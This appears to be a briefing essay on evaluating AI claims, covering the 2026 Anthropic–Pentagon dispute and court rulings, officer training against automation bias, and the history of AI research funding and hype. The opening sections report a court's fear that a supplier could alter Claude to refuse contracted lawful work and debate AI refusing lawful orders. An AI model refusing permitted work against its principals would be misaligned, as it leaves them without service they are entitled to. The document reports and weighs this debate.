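In 2026 a disagreement about fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, went to court. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude in military operations since 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. By Anthropic's account, the department began insisting in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

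Amodei (2026) set out the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's most capable AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but said that it had not accepted. He also wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it was free to choose another supplier.

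Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he still wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", which he called a common-sense request that would stop Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary, accused Amodei of wanting to "personally control" the US military.

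The two sides disagreed less about reliability than the headlines implied. Parnell did not claim that Claude could safely run an autonomous weapon, and Amodei did not publish an error rate, test or standard that would define "reliable enough". TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* said the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, which Parnell had denied. The Pentagon wanted a contract that did not forbid lawful uses. This matters because US policy requires human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, so a later official could lawfully seek to use Anthropic's models in them, even though Parnell did not.

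Both sides have a strong argument about authority. A commander can't have a supplier's product refuse a lawful order during a battle, and voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. But manufacturers routinely state what their products cannot safely do, and a supplier that believes its product will kill the wrong people in a particular use has good reason not to sell it for that use. An aircraft maker would support such a limit with test data, and Anthropic's case would be stronger if it had done the same.

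On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that buying from Anthropic posed a "supply-chain risk" to national security. Anthropic (2026) explained in its court brief that he had used two different laws, so the company sued in two places and got conflicting results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views.

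The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing work that the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but based their decision on its conduct rather than its motives. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed it. The full court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant it.

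None of these rulings settles whether Claude is reliable enough for any weapon. At a hearing in May, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools helped to justify the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Amodei had cited the same unpredictability to argue for his restriction. A briefer can leave the legal questions to lawyers and give officers questions to ask any supplier: What will the model refuse to do? Can you change it after delivery, and would we know? What is its error rate at our task, and who measured it?

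### Teaching officers and checking that it worked

By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI. It urges states to train people who use or approve such systems so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. The Pentagon's 2020 strategy for AI education divided its staff into six groups, from leaders to everyday users, with different training for each. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not yet formally defined its AI workforce or identified who belonged to it. Two years later the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, and offered free training in using it.

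Kahn and colleagues describe a West Point programme that goes further than a short course. Every cadet, including those who study English, learns the basics of AI and practises working with it. The academy's stated aim is "justified confidence", which means trusting a system as much as its measured accuracy deserves. The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is encouraging, but the experiment did not test them before and after the teaching.

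A unit can run a better test of its own training in under an hour. For each of a series of aircraft or vehicles, an officer writes down whether it is friend or enemy, sees the AI's advice, and then decides whether to change the answer. The instructor counts only the cases where the advice contradicted the officer's first answer, which avoids the problem in the West Point figures. In the invented results below, each officer faced 20 such cases, and the AI was right in ten of them.

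| When tested | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| After a lecture on AI's failures | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| After practice with feedback | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 16 of 20 |

After the lecture, the officers followed wrong advice much less often, but only because they had become more suspicious, and they lost as many right answers as they gained. An instructor who measured only automation bias would mistake this for success. Practice with feedback helps only if officers can learn when the system tends to fail, for example in snow or when a net covers part of a vehicle. The instructor should therefore use real errors from the operational tests and include a few in every later exercise, so that officers don't get used to a machine that is always right.

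## Briefing research funders

Unlike an army buying a machine, a research funder has to pay before there is anything to test. The people best able to advise the funder are usually applying for its money, or work with someone who is. They can mislead it without lying, because a researcher who has spent ten years on a method tends to believe in it, shows the demonstration that works, and knows that rival applicants will promise more.

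If the promises fail, sound work can lose support along with the rest. Funders can also become so wary that they turn down the next good idea.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed the public a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains that the system had only 250 words and six grammar rules but raised hopes of high-quality translation in the near future. IBM (1954) announced "an unqualified success". Leon Dostert, the Georgetown scholar behind the project, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one, but he predicted practical results in "five, perhaps three years".

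Ten years later the US government had spent about $20 million on the field. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for an independent review, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) began work in 1964. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired it.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared machine translation with human translation. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translations corrected by people, and $33 for work by outside translators. A government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words and promised 50 pages in 15 days, while the Air Force's machine system took an average of 109 days per document. Physics readers given uncorrected machine translations were 21% slower and understood 29% less than readers of human translations.

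ALPAC also found little need for machine translation. The government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. Two experts who worked for computer companies told the committee they would not advise their employers to offer machine translation. Funders can still usefully ask applicants whether their employer would pay for the work.

ALPAC saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It recommended practical help for human translators and support for computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) as a science. The reviewers feared that officials would read the report as a reason to cut both translation and linguistics, so Pierce added a statement asking for $2.5–3 million a year for basic research.

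Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Georgetown's project had received nothing since 1963, so the decline had already begun, and a few other projects continued into the 1970s. He also estimates that only $12–13 million of the $20 million total, which included the committee's own cost of $59,000, went to machine translation research in the United States.

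The committee was right about the systems of 1966. But it considered only the US government's need to read Russian, and it compared experimental systems translating ordinary scientific text with the 1954 demonstration, which used simple sentences. It also expected progress to come from linguistic theory. The advance came instead from IBM's speech researchers, who trained statistical models on huge amounts of text and applied the method to translation in the late 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Pierce had come close to this idea when he warned that small models of language had "proved seriously deceptive", but the computers of 1966 were far too weak to test it on a large scale.

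### The Lighthill report

In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any job in an organisation. By the early 1970s British officials wanted to know whether to keep funding AI research. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he described his report as the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion.

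Lighthill supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed ambitious attempts to unite them in a science of machine intelligence. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has 10 billion sequences to consider, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail on a slightly larger one.

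The council published Lighthill's survey together with replies, including one from Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973). The BBC recorded Lighthill debating Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy of Stanford on whether the general-purpose robot was "a mirage". McCarthy objected that Lighthill had left out the field's main subject, how to solve problems and represent information, whether in a brain or a factory. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he also observed that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers, which made his conclusions hard to check.

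The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, the most important AI centre in Britain. Lighthill had no stake in AI, but the council had chosen the question with an outcome in mind, so the exercise was not impartial. British funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which spent about £350 million of public and private money on computing, including AI.

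Lighthill was right that researchers had promised far too much and that their methods broke down on larger problems. He was too pessimistic about finding a way around the combinatorial explosion. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go, a game with far too many positions to search them all. It picked out promising moves using neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, had trained at Edinburgh.

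### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, presented a plan for machine intelligence in *Strategic Computing*. The original idea was to develop the underlying technology broadly. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think politicians would pay for that. He built the pitch around three products they could picture: a robot vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and software to help the Navy manage battles.

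DARPA spent more than $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. Much of this went on chips and computers. The planners assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved.

No outside committee assessed the programme as ALPAC had assessed machine translation. Drew McDermott of Yale gave the most accurate warning at a 1984 conference, where he described a worst case in which, within five years, the vehicles failed, companies lost interest, and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word "AI". *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that he thought this unlikely, but that much of it happened. DARPA abandoned its vehicle project at the end of 1987. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, conclude that the agency's leaders chose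 to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and moved on to high-performance computing.

The programme failed to deliver what Congress thought it was buying, but speech recognition made good progress, and the work on vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later self-driving cars. DARPA returned to the problem in 2004 with a $1 million prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. No vehicle got further than eight miles. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and the winning team received $2 million. Everyone knew in advance what counted as success, and DARPA owed no prize money if nobody achieved it. Prizes work less well for basic research, where nobody can yet specify what result should win.

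### Does hype cause AI winters?

Haigh disputes that the 1970s fit the cycle often used to describe these episodes, in which hype leads to disappointment and then to an "AI winter". Membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group grew from 1,241 in 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared, to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a weak measure of funding, since joining costs far less than running a laboratory, but the growth does show that interest did not collapse. TWiT, a technology podcast network, summarises his view as a funding "frost" at a few elite American laboratories, whose researchers later wrote much of the field's history.

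The cuts in AI funding also had causes other than hype. In 1973 Congress, worried about the Pentagon's influence over universities, barred DARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. The law would have applied even if researchers' promises had been well founded.

The simple story fits the late 1980s better. Companies had rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker DEC said two of them saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few companies could afford that. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and grants became harder to get.

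Hype alone still doesn't explain the collapse. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a bold idea whose practicality was disputed, won awards and attracted start-ups. Databases became standard in business because companies could use them without hiring a team of specialists to keep rewriting the rules. A funder would therefore learn more from the cost of keeping a system running than from how much publicity it gets.

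### Ideas that funders rejected too early

The history of neural networks is an example of the opposite error. In the late 1950s the US military paid for Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise images by adjusting 512 connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of adjustable connections cannot learn some simple patterns.

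Suppose such a network must respond only when exactly one of two lamps is on. It multiplies each lamp's signal by a weight, adds the results, and responds if the total exceeds a threshold t. It must not respond when both lamps are off, so t cannot be negative. It must respond to either lamp alone, so both weights must be greater than t. But then their sum is also greater than t, so the network wrongly responds when both lamps are on.

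The mathematics was correct, but it did not apply to networks with more layers. Many AI researchers still treated the whole approach as finished. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed it in two sentences, saying that no such attempt had "met with any degree of success". Yann LeCun remembers neural network research as practically dead and taboo, according to an interview quoted in *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues demonstrated a practical way to train networks with several layers. Ten years later, banks were using neural networks to read cheques. The main revival took place outside the leading American AI centres, at universities such as Toronto and Montreal.

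A large neural network programme in 1975 would probably have failed, because the computers and data of the time could not have produced today's systems. Funders could instead have kept a few groups going and recorded what would make them reconsider, such as a way to train several layers or a thousandfold fall in the price of computing. Most neglected ideas also stay unsuccessful. In the early 1990s "artificial life", the simulation of evolving organisms, attracted similar excitement and then faded.

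A small reserve for unfashionable work can still make sense, because a low success rate is not in itself a reason to refuse funding. If, for example, one neglected idea in fifty eventually returned 200 times its grant, equal grants to all fifty would return four times the total, despite a 2% success rate. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

### Hype in AI for science

VUB (2026) reported in January that three of its researchers saw a risk to the diversity of approaches within AI, which fits the view of the 74% in *AI Perception vs. Reality* who thought that hype drives research. These are opinions, but Hao and colleagues published measurements in Nature that month, based on 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower.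 The narrower range may be partly because AI works best on subjects that already have plenty of data, so hype need not be the cause.

Some results in AI for science look better than they are because the system was compared with a weak alternative. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed studies that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In 2024 they reported that 60 of the 76 papers (79%) that claimed to beat a standard method had compared their system with a weak version of it. A reviewer who knows AI but not fluid dynamics may miss this.

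Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan documented another common error, leakage, in which information about the correct answers gets into the data that a model learns from. In 2023 they listed 17 fields in which researchers had found such errors, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected the errors in several studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models did no better than an old statistical method.

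Claims that a material is new also need checking. In 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that an AI-guided robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the evidence and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. An even more basic check is whether the data can be trusted. An MIT doctoral student's paper claimed that an AI tool had helped scientists discover 44% more materials, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data.

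AI does contribute to science, and a funder who concluded otherwise would be just as wrong. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, proved accurate in a 2020 contest where all entrants worked on the same proteins under the same terms and the organisers kept the correct answers secret. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### How funders divide their money now

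Current programmes reflect different judgements about which problem matters most.

| Programme | Announced amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI, a group of ten US foundations (October 2025) | $500 million over five years | AI's effects on people, including work, education and democracy |
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research (February 2025) | About $40 million | Making advanced AI safe and controllable |
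| The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (February 2026) | £27 million | Keeping advanced AI under human control |
| NSF's AI research institutes (July 2025) | $100 million for five institutes and a hub | Better AI methods and uses in science |
| US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission (December 2025) | More than $320 million | AI for scientific discovery |

The amounts cover different periods, so they don't measure priorities. Humanity AI's $500 million, for example, is about $100 million a year. The categories also overlap, because a grant for control can speed up capabilities too. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

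Funders can compare proposals by asking what would happen without their money. Private investors already pay for many improvements in AI's abilities, so a public grant adds more when it supports work that a company could not profit from, such as modelling floods in a poor region. AI companies employ people to work on controlling AI, but outsiders cannot easily check that work. The companies have less reason to pay for studies of the harm their products do.

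OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are among the companies that back public programmes such as the Alignment Project. Their money allows more research, and their engineers may know which problems are urgent, but a funder should make sure the companies cannot reject a project because its results might embarrass them. It also helps to divide the budget between present harms, control and capabilities before anyone reads the applications, because otherwise the most exciting proposal tends to win, whichever problem it addresses.

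### Rewriting an inflated proposal

Consider an invented sentence from an application submitted in late 2026:

"Our AI scientist will revolutionise energy storage by discovering breakthrough battery materials ten times faster than human researchers."

No result could prove this wrong. A computer can list a million compounds in an afternoon, and the applicant could call that discovery even if nobody can make any of them. "Human researchers" might mean experts with modern software or students with none. The funder could ask for this instead:

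"By 31 December 2028 we will try to make 60 solid electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside a battery. Our model will choose 30, and experienced chemists with standard software and the same budget will choose the other 30. An outside laboratory will measure them. We see a 40% chance that at least five of the model's choices will reach a conductivity of 1 millisiemens per centimetre at room temperature and that they will outnumber the chemists' successes by at least two to one. If we cannot make at least three of the model's first ten choices by 31 December 2027, we will stop and return the remaining money."

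The minimum of five prevents a hollow victory. Without it, one good material from the model and none from the chemists would count as success. In January 2029 a reviewer might grade the project like this:

| Part | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The team tried to make all 60 materials | Done |
| Baseline | Both groups had the same budget and current software | Fair |
| Date | The outside laboratory reported on 15 December 2028 | Met |
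| Target | Seven of the model's choices reached the standard, and four of the chemists' | Missed by one |
| Probability | The applicant gave 40%, and the event did not happen | Brier score of 0.16 |
| Stopping condition | The team made six of the first ten by the end of 2027 | Right to continue |

The model found 75% more good materials than the chemists, and the applicant will probably point this out. But if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would give the model a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. The reviewer should record that the project missed its target and that the model's advantage is unproven. The funder may still pay for a larger trial.

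A funder can learn very little about an applicant's judgement from one forecast, but more from forecasts across many grants. Suppose the applicants for 30 funded projects put their chance of success at 60% on average. About 18 projects should then succeed, but only nine do. If the projects are independent, bad luck is very unlikely to explain the shortfall, and the funder should discount similar forecasts in the next round.

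Applicants will exaggerate their chances of success if the funder simply picks the highest probabilities. That rule would also favour safe, minor projects. A 10% chance of a result worth £50 million has an expected value of £5 million, compared with £1.8 million for a 90% chance of one worth £2 million. The funder should therefore consider the value of success as well as its probability, and an honest failure should not rule out another grant. Its own panel should write down a probability for each project before making the award. If the panel's forecasts turn out no better than the applicants', the funder needs different reviewers or a different way of questioning them.
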